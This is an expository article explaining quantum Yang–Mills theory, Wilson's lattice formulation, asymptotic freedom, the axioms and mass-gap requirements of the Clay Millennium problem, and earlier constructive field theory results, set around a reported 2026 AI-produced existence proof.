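# OpenAI's Yang–Mills existence proof and the Clay Millennium Prize problem

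## What is quantum Yang–Mills theory, and why was its existence in doubt?

Quantum Yang–Mills theory is the quantum theory of a gauge field whose symmetry group is non-commutative. Such theories describe the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and, with an additional field, the weak nuclear force. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the classical version in 1954. Physicists have calculated with the quantum version very successfully since the 1970s, but for half a century nobody could prove that the four-dimensional theory exists as a mathematical object. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this part of a Millennium Prize Problem, offering a million dollars for a proof that the theory exists and has a mass gap, a least positive energy for any excitation of the vacuum. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved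 that the theory exists.

### The gauge field

Electromagnetism is the simplest gauge theory. Physicists describe the electric and magnetic fields by a potential A, which assigns four numbers to each point of spacetime, one for each direction. The measurable fields, written together as F, depend on how these numbers change from point to point. In the notation of differential forms, F = dA, and in components, Fⱼₖ = ∂ⱼAₖ − ∂ₖAⱼ. Different potentials can give the same F, because adding the gradient of any function to A leaves F unchanged. Physicists call this freedom gauge symmetry. It can also be described using the wave function of a charged particle, whose phase can be rotated by a different angle at every point as long as A changes to compensate. Rotations of a phase form the group U(1), which is commutative because two rotations, such as 20 degrees and 30 degrees, give the same result in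 either order.

Yang and Mills allowed a larger group of internal rotations. In an SU(2) theory the rotations are 2×2 unitary matrices with determinant 1, in an SU(3) theory they are 3×3, and the order in which one multiplies two such matrices matters. The group that acts separately at each point of spacetime is the gauge group. The potential now assigns to each point and direction a matrix, which represents an infinitesimal rotation, and the field strength gains a term: F = dA + A∧A, or in components

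Fⱼₖ = ∂ⱼAₖ − ∂ₖAⱼ + [Aⱼ, Aₖ], where [B, C] = BC − CB.

If the matrices commute, the bracket is zero and the formula reduces to Maxwell's. Mathematicians call F the curvature because it measures how far an internal direction turns when it is carried around a tiny square back to its starting point.

The dynamics come from the action, a single number attached to each possible field. Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the Millennium problem, write it as

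S = (1/4g²) ∫ Tr F∧∗F,

which one can read as (1/4g²)∫Tr F², the total squared curvature. The sign convention for the trace makes S positive. The number g is the coupling. Since F contains a product of two A's, the action contains products of three and four, and these are the field's interactions with itself; a small g makes them weak. Electromagnetism has no such terms. Photons carry no electric charge, whereas gluons, the quanta of the strong force's field, do carry the charge on which that force acts, as Kronfeld (2012), in *Lattice Gauge Theory and the Origin of Mass*, explains. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks or other matter, is therefore already an interacting theory. Quantum chromodynamics, or QCD, is SU(3) Yang–Mills theory with quarks added.

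### An average over all fields

A classical field satisfies the equations that follow from the action. In Richard Feynman's formulation of quantum theory one averages over every possible field instead, and each field enters with the weight exp(iS), in suitable units. These weights are complex numbers of size one, so the sum oscillates without settling. Physicists get round this by treating time as an imaginary quantity. The substitution, known as Wick rotation, turns spacetime into ordinary four-dimensional Euclidean space, in which time is a direction like the others, and it turns the weight into exp(−S). Fields with a lot of curvature now count for little. Chatterjee (2018), in *Yang-Mills for probabilists*, gives the result as a formal probability measure, which with the coupling absorbed into S is

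dμ(A) = (1/Z) exp(−S(A)) dA.

Here dA stands for a volume measure that treats all fields equally, a product of one factor for each point of space. Z is the constant that should make the total probability 1.

This has the form of a problem in statistical mechanics, where one averages over the states of a gas or a magnet, with g² in place of temperature. The correlation functions are the averages of products of fields at several points. If a full set of them satisfies certain axioms, one can use it to rebuild the quantum theory in real time. *STATS 369* (Lin, 2025), notes on a course by Chatterjee, describes the work in that order: one first constructs a random field, then uses functional analysis to obtain the space of quantum states and the energy operator.

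The formula for dμ has no meaning as written, because infinite-dimensional space has no ordinary notion of volume. Chatterjee notes that any naive attempt to define one gives Z = ∞. Gauge symmetry adds another infinity, because each field has infinitely many equivalent copies with the same weight.

Having infinitely many dimensions does not by itself prevent a rigorous definition. Brownian motion has a similar formal description, and mathematicians define it rigorously by other means. They can also construct a non-interacting field, because its action is quadratic and its measure is an infinite-dimensional bell curve. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) wrote out the four-dimensional construction in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

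The difficulty comes from the interaction. A typical field under such a measure is so rough that it has no value at a point, only averages over small regions, so a product such as A∧A is undefined at a single point. In two or three dimensions, the interaction weakens at smaller distances, and mathematicians have learned to subtract the remaining infinities for several simpler theories. Four dimensions is the borderline case because, according to classical scaling, the interaction is equally strong at every scale.

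### Wilson's lattice

In 1974 the physicist Kenneth Wilson replaced continuous space with a grid, or lattice, with spacing a. He did so partly because he lacked the skills to work with the continuum theory and thought a lattice version would be easier for him, according to a recollection of his that Kronfeld quotes.

Wilson's variables are group elements on the links of the grid. For neighbouring sites x and y there is a matrix U(x,y) in the gauge group, which carries internal directions from x to y, and U(y,x) is its inverse. The smallest closed path is a square of four links, a plaquette, and the product of the matrices around it is

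Uₚ = U(x₁,x₂) U(x₂,x₃) U(x₃,x₄) U(x₄,x₁).

If the field has no curvature there, Uₚ is the identity matrix I. Wilson's action adds up Re Tr(I − Uₚ) over all plaquettes, and a configuration has the weight exp(−β × that sum). The parameter β is an inverse coupling, proportional to 1/g². (Lattice physicists usually divide the trace by N, and then β = 2N/g² for SU(N), the convention in *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026).)

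It takes a short calculation, which Chatterjee sets out, to see what this has to do with Tr F². Start from a smooth potential A and put U = exp(aAⱼ) on each link in direction j. Opposite sides of the plaquette run in opposite directions, so the terms of order a nearly cancel, and the small mismatch between them leaves a²(∂ⱼAₖ − ∂ₖAⱼ). Multiplying the exponentials in order leaves the commutator a²[Aⱼ, Aₖ]. Together these make Uₚ approximately exp(a²Fⱼₖ). The matrix Fⱼₖ is skew-Hermitian, so its trace is imaginary and the real part removes the linear term. The first term to survive is the square:

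Re Tr(I − Uₚ) ≈ −½ a⁴ Tr(Fⱼₖ²).

(Squares of these matrices have negative trace, so the right-hand side is positive.) In four dimensions, a⁴ is the volume of one grid cell, so the sum over plaquettes approximates the Yang–Mills integral.

A finite grid has finitely many links, and each U ranges over a compact group with finite total volume, so every average is an ordinary finite integral. Kronfeld remarks that mathematicians would say of these integrals that "they exist". Gauge symmetry also survives exactly, because separate rotations at the sites cancel in the trace around any closed path. The grid breaks the symmetry of space under arbitrary rotations, which has to return in the limit.

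A Wilson loop is the trace of the product of link matrices around any closed path. For a rectangle with sides R and T, with T long, its average behaves like exp(−V(R)T), where V(R) is the energy of a quark and an antiquark held at distance R. If V grows in proportion to R, the average falls off exponentially with the area of the rectangle and the pair can never separate, which is quark confinement. Wilson found this area law on the lattice at strong coupling, where β is small. But the area law also holds at small β for U(1), even though electromagnetism does not confine electrons. Alan Guth explained this by showing that the four-dimensional U(1) lattice theory loses the area law once β is large, and Jürg Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer later gave a fully rigorous proof. A result about a coarse, strongly coupled lattice may therefore not apply to the continuum theory.

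### Two limits

Getting from Wilson's lattice to Yang–Mills theory on all of space takes two limits. In the infinite-volume limit, the box that contains the grid, often a torus (a box whose opposite faces are joined), grows without bound. Chatterjee wrote in 2018 that, even on a lattice, nobody knew in general whether this limit is unique at large β above two dimensions. In the continuum limit, the grid spacing a goes to zero.

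As the lattice spacing a shrinks, β must change too. The pure lattice theory has only this one parameter, and it gives every length as a number of lattice steps. Suppose the correlation between two small loops dies away over ξ steps, a physical distance of ξa. If β stays fixed, so does ξ, and the distance shrinks to zero with a. Keeping the distance fixed means doubling ξ each time a is halved, so β must approach a critical value at which ξ is infinite, much as a magnet's correlation length becomes infinite at its critical temperature. The bare coupling g₀ is the value of g in the lattice action, and *Lattice Gauge Theory*, a primer on the subject, places the critical point at g₀ = 0. The continuum theory, if it exists, is the limit of a sequence of lattice theories, each with its own g₀(a).

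The observables may need adjusting too. In his formulation of the problem for rectangular Wilson loops, Chatterjee subtracts a term from the logarithm of the average before taking the limit. This term is proportional to the loop's perimeter and grows without bound as the lattice spacing a shrinks. He added that he could not tell whether the subtraction was necessary, because nothing had been proved.

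Such a limit can fail in several ways. The averages may grow without bound, or they may approach different values along different sequences of spacings. They may also converge to a field with no interaction, an outcome known as triviality. Jaffe and Witten cite proofs that this happens for the simplest interacting field, a single scalar field with a quartic self-interaction, in five or more dimensions. They expected the same in four dimensions, and mathematicians have since confirmed it.

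### Asymptotic freedom

Physicists expected Yang–Mills theory to escape this fate because of a calculation that David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, published in 1973. It gives the strength of the interaction as a function of distance. To the first order at which quantum corrections appear (one loop, in the jargon), and without a constant that does not affect the argument, Kronfeld's version is

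1/g²(r) = 1/g₀²(a) + b₀ ln(a²/r²), with b₀ = 11N/48π² for SU(N) without quarks.

The sign of b₀ decides everything. In quantum electrodynamics it is negative, and the coupling grows at short distances. In Yang–Mills theory it is positive and the coupling shrinks, which is asymptotic freedom. If one now chooses g₀(a) so that the right-hand side no longer depends on a, the formula becomes

g²(r) = 1 / (b₀ ln(1/r²Λ²)),

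where Λ is a fixed scale, the inverse of a length. For SU(3), b₀ is about 0.07. At a tenth of the length 1/Λ the formula gives g² ≈ 3.1, and at a thousandth it gives about 1.04. The decline is slow, but it goes all the way to zero. Near r = 1/Λ the formula blows up, which means only that the approximation has failed; confinement and the mass gap belong to that range of distances, where the interaction is strong.

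Setting r equal to the lattice spacing a shows how to tune the coupling for the continuum limit. As a shrinks, g₀²(a) must fall like 1/(b₀ ln(1/a²Λ²)), and β must grow like the logarithm of 1/a. The earlier classical calculation, in which the powers of a cancel, would have left β constant. *The Problem Of Scales*, a set of lectures on renormalization, works out the next corrections to g₀ and finds that the rest can be dropped without changing the limit.

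This is why physicists are confident. The infinities of a quantum field theory come from short distances, where this theory is nearly free, so approximate calculations become more accurate where the infinities would be expected to cause trouble. *Flavored aspects of QCD thermodynamics from Lattice QCD* (2022) concludes that, with proper tuning, the behaviour at g = 0 implies that a non-trivial continuum limit exists.

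A mathematician would not accept this implication as proved, because the formula comes from a power series in g, and Jaffe and Witten point out that such series diverge in most known examples. The series also describes small fluctuations, so a proof has to control the rare configurations with large fields separately. A small minority of specialists even doubted the conclusion. *The case against asymptotic freedom* allows the critical value of β to be finite or infinite, and Chatterjee, while reporting the general belief in logarithmic growth, called the question open. Before a construction existed, no theorem ruled out the doubters' view.

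### Prediction and proof

Physicists used the theory anyway. They evaluate the lattice integrals by computer at several small spacings and extrapolate to zero spacing. Kronfeld reviews how such calculations account for the mass of everyday objects. Electrons supply less than a thousandth of it, and nearly all the rest is the energy of quarks and gluons confined in protons and neutrons. Each simulation uses a finite lattice, so physicists have to assume that the limit exists. The results match experiment well enough to support this assumption strongly, but they could agree to a few decimal places even if no exact theory existed.

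To prove existence is to show that the limiting correlation functions exist, describe an interacting theory, and satisfy the axioms from which a quantum theory follows. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026), a physics blog post, says the practical value of such a proof lies in disputed corner cases, where a sceptic might not trust the usual approximations and physicists had no exact definition to fall back on. *Wilson loop expectations as sums over surfaces on the plane* (Park, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2023) said that the lattice theory was easy to define rigorously, but that defining a satisfactory continuum theory was a major open problem in three or more dimensions. In April 2026, shortly before OpenAI's announcement, *Universal dualities for Wilson loops in lattice Yang-Mills* (2026) still described the four-dimensional construction as a great challenge.

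OpenAI's proof comes with a version for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Lean can settle whether the formal statement has been derived correctly, but not whether the statement means what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, contains a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed but that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero.

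## What does the official problem ask for?

The intended meaning of the Yang–Mills problem is on record in the official description, which Jaffe and Witten wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute. They also helped to choose the problem. According to the Institute's book of official descriptions, which reprints Jaffe and Witten's text, the two of them, Alain Connes and Andrew Wiles made up the board that selected the Millennium problems. The formal statement is only two sentences long. To solve the problem, one must construct a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory on R⁴ for every compact simple gauge group, establish certain axioms for it, and prove that it has a mass gap. The paragraphs just before this statement explain what Jaffe and Witten mean by a quantum Yang–Mills theory and by a mass gap, and they add several conditions. Together these come to seven requirements:

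1. The proof covers every compact simple gauge group.
2. The theory extends over all of R⁴, not just a box or a torus.
3. The theory is non-trivial.
4. It satisfies axioms at least as strong as the Wightman axioms and the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms.
5. It has local operators that correspond to the gauge-invariant polynomials in the curvature F and its covariant derivatives, such as Tr FᵢⱼFₖₗ(x).
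6. At short distances, the correlation functions of these operators agree with asymptotic freedom and perturbation theory. This includes the existence of a stress tensor and of an operator product expansion with the predicted singularities.
7. There is a mass gap Δ > 0, and the mass m is finite.

### The group, the space and the interaction

Compactness keeps the integrals on Wilson's lattice finite. A simple group is non-commutative and does not split into smaller independent pieces. The compact simple groups are the five exceptional groups and the families SU(N), SO(N) and Sp(N), except for a few small cases such as SO(2) and SO(4). U(1), the group of electromagnetism, is not among them. Photons can have arbitrarily little energy, so electromagnetism has no mass gap.

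The problem is harder because a proof must cover every group. Witten (2002) suggested in *Physical Law and the Quest for Mathematical Understanding* that the simplest case might be SU(n) for sufficiently large n, because the theory may then be equivalent to a string theory in which 1/n measures the strength of the interaction. A proof that worked only for large n would only partly satisfy requirement 1 and might not cover SU(3), the group of the strong force.

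Jaffe and Witten do not define "non-trivial", but it most naturally means that the theory must have an interaction, as in their discussion of scalar fields. Requirement 3 is needed because a free field with a positive mass also satisfies the axioms on all of R⁴ and has a mass gap. Physicists have known this example since the 1940s, and it served as a model for the first sets of axioms.

### The Wightman axioms

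The Wightman axioms describe a quantum field theory in ordinary spacetime. Its states are vectors in a Hilbert space, a space (usually with infinitely many dimensions) in which vectors have lengths and angles. In quantum mechanics, squared lengths give probabilities, so they must not be negative. Every translation, rotation or change of velocity in spacetime acts on the states as a unitary operator, one that preserves lengths. The Hamiltonian H, which represents energy, generates translations in time, and the axioms require H ≥ 0. One state, the vacuum Ω, is unique up to a phase and stays the same under all these transformations, so HΩ = 0.

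The field φ attaches an operator to each point, but only its averages over small regions, φ(f) = ∫ f(x)φ(x) d⁴x with f a smooth function, are true operators. When one moves the whole system, the field must move with it. Finally, if no light signal can pass between x and y, then

φ(x)φ(y) = φ(y)φ(x),

so that a measurement at one point cannot disturb a measurement at the other. (For two fields of the type that describes electrons, the right-hand side has a minus sign.)

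All this information is contained in the vacuum correlation functions

Wₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ⟨Ω, φ(x₁)…φ(xₙ)Ω⟩.

Wightman's reconstruction theorem, summarised in nLab's *Osterwalder-Schrader theorem*, lets one recover the fields from the full set of functions Wₙ. One can therefore state the axioms as properties of these functions alone.

In *Axioms for Euclidean Green's Functions* (1973), Osterwalder and Schrader found the matching properties of the Euclidean correlation functions, Sₙ(x₁, …, xₙ). The two lists correspond as follows.

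| Property | Wₙ in ordinary spacetime | Sₙ in Euclidean space |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Limited singularities and limited growth | The same, but only where the points are distinct |
| Symmetry of space | No change under translations, rotations and changes of velocity | No change under translations and four-dimensional rotations |
| Positivity | No state has negative squared length | Reflection positivity |
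| Order of the fields | Fields commute if no light signal connects them | The order never matters |
| Clustering | Distant groups of fields become independent | The same |
| Energy | Never negative | Follows from the first three properties |

### How reflection positivity produces a quantum theory

Since the Euclidean functions are averages under a probability measure, one might expect positivity to come for free, because the average of a square cannot be negative. Reflection positivity is a different condition. Choose one direction of Euclidean space as time and imagine a mirror at time zero. Let F be any combination of products of fields at positive times, and let θF be the complex conjugate of its mirror image, which involves only negative times. The condition is

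⟨(θF) F⟩ ≥ 0 for every such F.

An example with a single quantity φ(t), whose average is zero, shows that this is a real restriction. Write S(t) for the correlation between its values at two moments separated by t. Put F = c₁φ(t₁) + c₂φ(t₂) with real numbers c₁ and c₂. The mirror image of t₁ lies at a distance t₁ + t₂ from t₂, so the condition becomes

c₁² S(2t₁) + 2c₁c₂ S(t₁ + t₂) + c₂² S(2t₂) ≥ 0.

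If S(t) = exp(−mt), the left-hand side is the square of c₁exp(−mt₁) + c₂exp(−mt₂), so the condition holds. It fails for S(t) = exp(−t²). With t₁ = ½, t₂ = 1, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −6, the left-hand side is 0.368 − 1.265 + 0.659 = −0.238. A random process with this correlation exists, and one could simulate it on a computer, but it does not come from a quantum theory.

Osterwalder and Schrader build the Hilbert space directly out of the condition. Each F counts as a state, with the inner product

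(F, G) = ⟨(θF) G⟩.

Reflection positivity guarantees that the squared length (F, F) is not negative. Some nonzero F may have length zero, so two F count as the same state if their difference has length zero. Adding the limits of Cauchy sequences then completes the space.

The Hamiltonian comes from shifting F in time. Let T(t) move every field in F later by t, which keeps F on the positive side of the mirror. Only the separation between the two sides matters, so it makes no difference which side one shifts, and (T(t)F, G) = (F, T(t)G). The Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two lengths, then gives

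‖T(t)F‖² = (F, T(2t)F) ≤ ‖F‖ ‖T(2t)F‖.

One can apply the same inequality to T(2t)F, then to T(4t)F, and so on. After n steps, with N = 2ⁿ,

‖T(t)F‖ ≤ ‖F‖^(1−1/N) · ‖T(Nt)F‖^(1/N).

Under the regularity axiom, ‖T(Nt)F‖ grows no faster than some power of N, and the N-th root of such a power tends to 1. Therefore ‖T(t)F‖ ≤ ‖F‖, so a shift never lengthens a vector. Since successive shifts add up, there is a self-adjoint operator H with T(t) = exp(−tH), and H ≥ 0 because the lengths do not grow. Multiplying t by i turns exp(−tH) into exp(−itH), the usual time-evolution operator in quantum mechanics. Osterwalder and Schrader called it surprising that positive energy follows from the other axioms.

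Their original proof of the full equivalence contained an error. MathWorld's *Osterwalder-Schrader Axioms* notes that a second paper corrected the argument in 1975. The corrected proof needs one more assumption, a "linear growth condition", which limits how badly Sₙ may behave as the number of fields n increases. According to nLab, this condition can be hard to verify. The error was in continuing all the time variables to real values together. That step comes after the construction of the Hilbert space and the Hamiltonian described above, so they do not depend on it. Jaffe and Witten cite both papers. A proof that takes the Euclidean route to requirement 4 should therefore also verify the growth condition, or establish the Wightman axioms in some other way.

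Reflection positivity is easy to prove for a lattice construction. It holds exactly on Wilson's lattice, and it still holds in the continuum limit because a limit of non-negative numbers is non-negative. Jaffe and Witten call this a major advantage, because few methods can restore the property once an approximation has destroyed it. Symmetry under four-dimensional rotations needs a separate proof because the lattice breaks it.

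### What makes the theory Yang–Mills

Neither set of axioms involves a gauge group. A theory could satisfy all the axioms and have interactions and a mass gap, yet be unrelated to gluons. Requirements 5 and 6 connect the abstract theory to the Yang–Mills action.

Jaffe and Witten ask for operators that correspond to gauge-invariant expressions in F and its covariant derivatives, rather than to the potential A, whose value depends on the choice of gauge. A covariant derivative adds a commutator with A to the ordinary derivative, so that the result transforms under gauge rotations in the same way as F. The trace of a product of F and its covariant derivatives does not depend on the gauge. The simplest such traces have the form Tr FᵢⱼFₖₗ.

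In a footnote, Jaffe and Witten add that they expect the space of classical polynomials up to a given dimension d to correspond to the space of local operators up to dimension d. Dimension here counts powers of inverse length, and F has dimension 2 while Tr F² has dimension 4. They say one cannot expect a natural one-to-one match between individual classical expressions and quantum operators. Defining a product of fields at a single point requires a subtraction, and there is some freedom in what to subtract. For example, adding a constant to the operator for Tr F² gives an equally good candidate.

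Having operators with the right labels would prove little if their correlation functions were wrong. This is why requirement 6 concerns short distances, where asymptotic freedom makes calculation reliable. For two copies of Tr F² at a small distance r, counting dimensions gives 1/r⁸, and the leading quantum calculation multiplies this by the square of g²(r), the running coupling from the asymptotic-freedom formula:

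⟨Tr F²(x) Tr F²(0)⟩ ≈ C g⁴(r)/r⁸,

where C is a constant that one can calculate. If r shrinks from a tenth to a thousandth of the length 1/Λ, the factor 1/r⁸ grows by 10¹⁶ while g⁴ falls to a ninth. The second effect looks negligible beside the first, but it is the part that identifies the theory, because b₀, the constant in that formula, depends on the gauge group and on the self-interaction of the field. Witten describes the general pattern in the same terms: at short distances the correlation functions differ only logarithmically from the semiclassical formulas.

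The operator product expansion extends this to products of operators inside any correlation function. When x is close to 0, one can replace two operators by a sum of single ones,

A(x)B(0) ≈ Σₖ Cₖ(x) Oₖ(0),

where the coefficients Cₖ(x) are ordinary functions that may blow up as x approaches 0. Perturbation theory predicts how each of them blows up. If A and B are both Tr F², the most singular term is a multiple of the identity operator, and its coefficient is the function C g⁴(r)/r⁸ above.

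The stress tensor Tᵢⱼ is a local operator that gives the density and flow of energy and momentum. The Wightman axioms supply a total energy H, but not a density T₀₀ whose integral over space is H. Requirement 6 therefore goes beyond requirement 4 and needs a separate proof. Elsewhere in their text, Jaffe and Witten hope that future sets of axioms will include a stress tensor and an operator product expansion.

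### The mass gap

The spectrum of H is the set of possible energies. A theory has a mass gap Δ if the vacuum has energy 0 and the spectrum contains nothing strictly between 0 and Δ. The mass m is the supremum of all such Δ, or the full width of the gap. (In units where the speed of light is 1, energy and mass are the same quantity.) A free particle of mass m and momentum p has energy √(m² + p²), so its possible energies are all the values from m upwards, and the gap lies between the vacuum and the particle at rest. If m is zero, as for the photon, the possible energies extend down to 0 and there is no gap.

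Requiring m to be finite excludes a theory whose only state is the vacuum. Such a theory would have no energies above zero, so every positive Δ would count as a gap and m would be infinite.

A gap makes correlations die away exponentially with distance. Take a local operator O, averaged over a small region, and subtract a constant if necessary so that its vacuum average is zero. By the construction of H, the correlation between O at Euclidean time 0 and at time t is

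⟨OΩ, exp(−tH) OΩ⟩ = Σ |c_E|² exp(−Et),

where c_E is the component of the vector OΩ with energy E (for a continuous range of energies, the sum becomes an integral). Since the vacuum average of O is zero, OΩ has no vacuum component. Every energy in the sum is then at least Δ, and the correlation is at most exp(−Δt)‖OΩ‖². Euclidean space has no preferred direction, so the same decay holds between two points in space. Jaffe and Witten write it as

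|⟨Ω, O(x)O(y)Ω⟩| ≤ exp(−C|x−y|)

for any positive C below Δ, provided that x and y are far enough apart. Taking C a little smaller than Δ absorbs the constant in front.

Conversely, if O can create a state of energy E from the vacuum, that state contributes a term that decays no faster than exp(−Et), so a low-energy state would make the correlation decay slowly. Osterwalder and Schrader remark that exponential clustering of the Euclidean functions is equivalent to a mass gap. One can therefore prove the gap by showing that all correlations decay at some common exponential rate, without working out the spectrum of H. On a lattice, this requires the correlation length ξa to stay finite as a goes to zero; in the limit, the longest such length is 1/m.

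The physical reason for expecting the gap, according to Jaffe and Witten, is that the nuclear force is strong but has a short range. A massless particle would carry a force over long distances, as the photon does.

### Boxes and tori

When Jaffe and Witten wrote the problem description, nobody had constructed an interacting four-dimensional theory that satisfied the axioms. They therefore said that a complete construction of Yang–Mills theory on a compact space, such as a four-dimensional torus, would be a major breakthrough, and they saw good signs that known methods could be extended to achieve it. Such a construction would not solve the problem, though, because the theory must be on R⁴ (requirement 2).

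A proof also needs a lower bound on the gap that is the same for every size of box, or, in Jaffe and Witten's phrase, a gap "uniform in the volume". A gap in a finite box is not enough, because even electromagnetism has one. A photon on a torus of side L cannot have a wavelength longer than L, so its energy is at least 2π/L, but this minimum falls to zero as the torus grows. Jaffe and Witten knew of no idea that pointed towards a proof of a uniform gap, and of no method for taking the infinite-volume limit.

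In a second footnote, Jaffe and Witten reject "weak existence", or existence by compactness, as a solution on its own to the existence part of the problem. Any bounded sequence of numbers has a convergent subsequence, and the same is true of suitably bounded correlation functions. A mathematician who can bound the correlation functions on a series of lattices therefore gets some limit with little further work. But this argument shows very little about the limit, which might lack rotational symmetry, have no interaction, or depend on the subsequence. Jaffe and Witten accept compactness as a step in a longer proof if other techniques establish the limit's properties, such as the axioms and the mass gap.

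### Why existence and the gap form one problem

A proof of existence alone would matter more to mathematicians than to physicists. In 2002 Witten predicted that physicists would feel that asymptotic freedom already explained why the theory exists, and that mathematicians had "merely succeeded in supplying the ε's and δ's". For mathematicians it would be a milestone, because it would bring most of the standard model of particle physics within reach of rigorous work. A proof of the gap would teach physicists something as well. They have good evidence for the gap from experiments and computer simulations, but Witten knew of no satisfactory theoretical explanation, even a non-rigorous one. He allowed that physicists might have less to learn from a proof if someone found a good heuristic argument first.

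The first part also concerns short distances, and the second concerns long ones. Witten compares this to solving an equation for how a system changes with time. If the equation is well defined, the system's behaviour is known for short times, but solving the equation also requires knowing the behaviour for long times. In Yang–Mills theory, asymptotic freedom gives the behaviour at short distances, and the mass gap determines it at long ones.

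Perturbation theory cannot bridge the two. Solving the running-coupling formula for the scale Λ in terms of the bare coupling g₀ at lattice spacing a gives

Λ = (1/a) exp(−1/(2b₀g₀²)),

and since Λ is the only scale in the theory, the mass must be proportional to it. As g₀ goes to zero, this function vanishes faster than any power of g₀, so every term of its power series around g₀ = 0 is zero. A proof could meet requirement 6 to every order of perturbation theory and still give no information about requirement 7.

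There are also mathematical reasons for joining the parts. Jaffe and Witten suggest that a gap uniform in the volume may be fundamental to proving that the infinite-volume limit exists, since distant regions of a large box would then hardly affect each other. They also hope that exponential decay would let geometers extend results from R⁴ to curved four-dimensional spaces.

Witten wanted a problem that was central in physics, important in mathematics and representative of the difficulties of quantum field theory. He also thought this one was "too hard for now", and he recommended practice problems in two and three dimensions.

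### What the description leaves to judgment

Jaffe and Witten wrote that mathematicians had neither an example nor a precise definition of a four-dimensional quantum gauge theory. Anyone who solves the problem therefore has to supply part of the definition, and other people have to decide whether it is the right one. By contrast, mathematicians can write the Riemann hypothesis as a single formal statement.

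Most of the uncertainty is in requirements 5 and 6. They come from the explanatory paragraph, where Jaffe and Witten write that the correlation functions "should agree" with the predictions "described in textbooks", without saying for how many operators one must check this or to what order in perturbation theory. The formal statement mentions only the axioms and the gap. Requirements 5 and 6 are still best read as binding, with some latitude about how much of the textbook theory a proof has to reproduce. Without them, any interacting theory with a gap would do, and the words "Yang–Mills" in the formal statement would have no content.

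A smaller question is whether requirement 4 includes asymptotic completeness, the condition that every state should look like a collection of separate particles in the distant past and future. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Quantum field theory, axioms for* includes it among Wightman's axioms. The list that Osterwalder and Schrader take from Streater and Wightman's textbook, which Jaffe and Witten cite, does not include it. Jaffe and Witten also treat it as an open problem even for simpler theories, so they are unlikely to have meant to require it.

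The official problem description also names several natural extensions that are not part of the problem, including quark confinement, theories with matter, arbitrary four-dimensional spaces, and an isolated one-particle state, meaning a second gap above the lightest particle. A solution does not have to prove that the theory is unique or that different lattices lead to the same limit. Any method of construction is acceptable, including an exact solution.

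With this much left open, 4 gravitons had expected the existence question to be partly a social problem, in which one group might be sure of a solution that another found quite unsatisfactory. The Clay Mathematics Institute likewise bases its prize rules on broad acceptance as well as correctness (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). The difficulty arose in the review of OpenAI's proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the statement of a reviewing committee that includes Jaffe, reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was a little too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, and that the committee had to write stronger tests.

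## What had been proved before the announcement?

Jaffe and Witten could ask for a theory that satisfies the Wightman axioms because mathematicians already had interacting theories that did, though only in two or three spacetime dimensions. These theories were constructed using constructive field theory, which starts from approximations with finite integrals and proves that the results converge. Researchers in this field had also proved partial results about four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory before OpenAI's announcement, the main ones more than thirty years earlier.

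### Interacting fields in fewer dimensions

The simplest interacting example is φ⁴ theory, which has a single real-valued field φ. James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and others constructed it in two dimensions around 1970 and in three dimensions by 1976. To the action of a free field one adds the integral of

λφ⁴ + ½σφ² + c.

As Jaffe and Witten describe the method, one first removes the Fourier components of φ that vary faster than a cutoff κ and confines the interaction to a finite volume. If σ and c stay fixed as κ grows, the averages diverge. One therefore lets them vary in the way that perturbation theory suggests:

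σ = αλ + βλ², c = γλ + δλ² + ελ³.

In two dimensions only α and γ need to depend on κ, and in three dimensions all five coefficients do. The coefficients grow without bound, but the averages of products of fields converge.

Dimensional analysis shows why so few terms are enough. In three dimensions, λ and κ have units of inverse length, and σ has units of inverse length squared. The term of order λⁿ in σ therefore behaves like λⁿκ²⁻ⁿ. It grows in proportion to κ for n = 1, grows logarithmically for n = 2, and stays finite for n ≥ 3. The constant c has units of inverse length cubed, so its divergences stop after n = 3. In four dimensions, λ has no units, and divergences appear at every order.

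At weak coupling, the two-dimensional theories satisfy the Wightman axioms and have a mass gap. Their particles scatter off each other, and the scattering agrees term by term with perturbation theory. Existence does not guarantee a mass gap. In two dimensions, φ⁴ theory exists for every positive λ, but its gap shrinks continuously to zero as λ rises to a critical value.

Gauge theories were harder to construct. When Jaffe and Witten wrote the official description, they knew of only one interacting gauge theory for which anyone had verified all the axioms. This was the two-dimensional abelian Higgs model, a U(1) gauge field coupled to a charged scalar field, which David Brydges, Jürg Fröhlich and Erhard Seiler had constructed. Christopher King later took the continuum limit of the three-dimensional version. In 1987 Bruce Driver obtained a continuum limit of a four-dimensional lattice gauge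 theory, but its group was U(1) and the limit was a free field.

### Yang–Mills theory in two dimensions

In two dimensions, pure Yang–Mills theory can be solved exactly even for non-commutative groups. The curvature has only one independent component, F₁₂. On the plane, one can always choose an axial gauge, in which A₁ = 0. The commutator [A₁, A₂] then vanishes and F₁₂ = ∂₁A₂, so the action is quadratic and the measure is Gaussian. In three dimensions, the same choice leaves the commutator [A₂, A₃], so the interaction remains.

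The two-dimensional theory can also be solved on a lattice. On the plane, the matrices around different plaquettes are independent random rotations. With a suitable choice of action, the product of two neighbouring matrices has the same type of distribution as the matrix around a single plaquette with their combined area. Refining the lattice then changes nothing at larger scales, so the continuum limit is easy to take. Bringmann, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation*, stress that this invariance is very specific to the pure theory in two dimensions. Chatterjee reviews a long series of successful constructions based on such ideas and adds that none of them helps in higher dimensions.

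### Balaban's programme

Tadeusz Balaban did the most important work on three and four dimensions in a series of papers between 1983 and 1989. He used the renormalisation group, a method that deals with the fluctuations of a field one length scale at a time, starting with the shortest.

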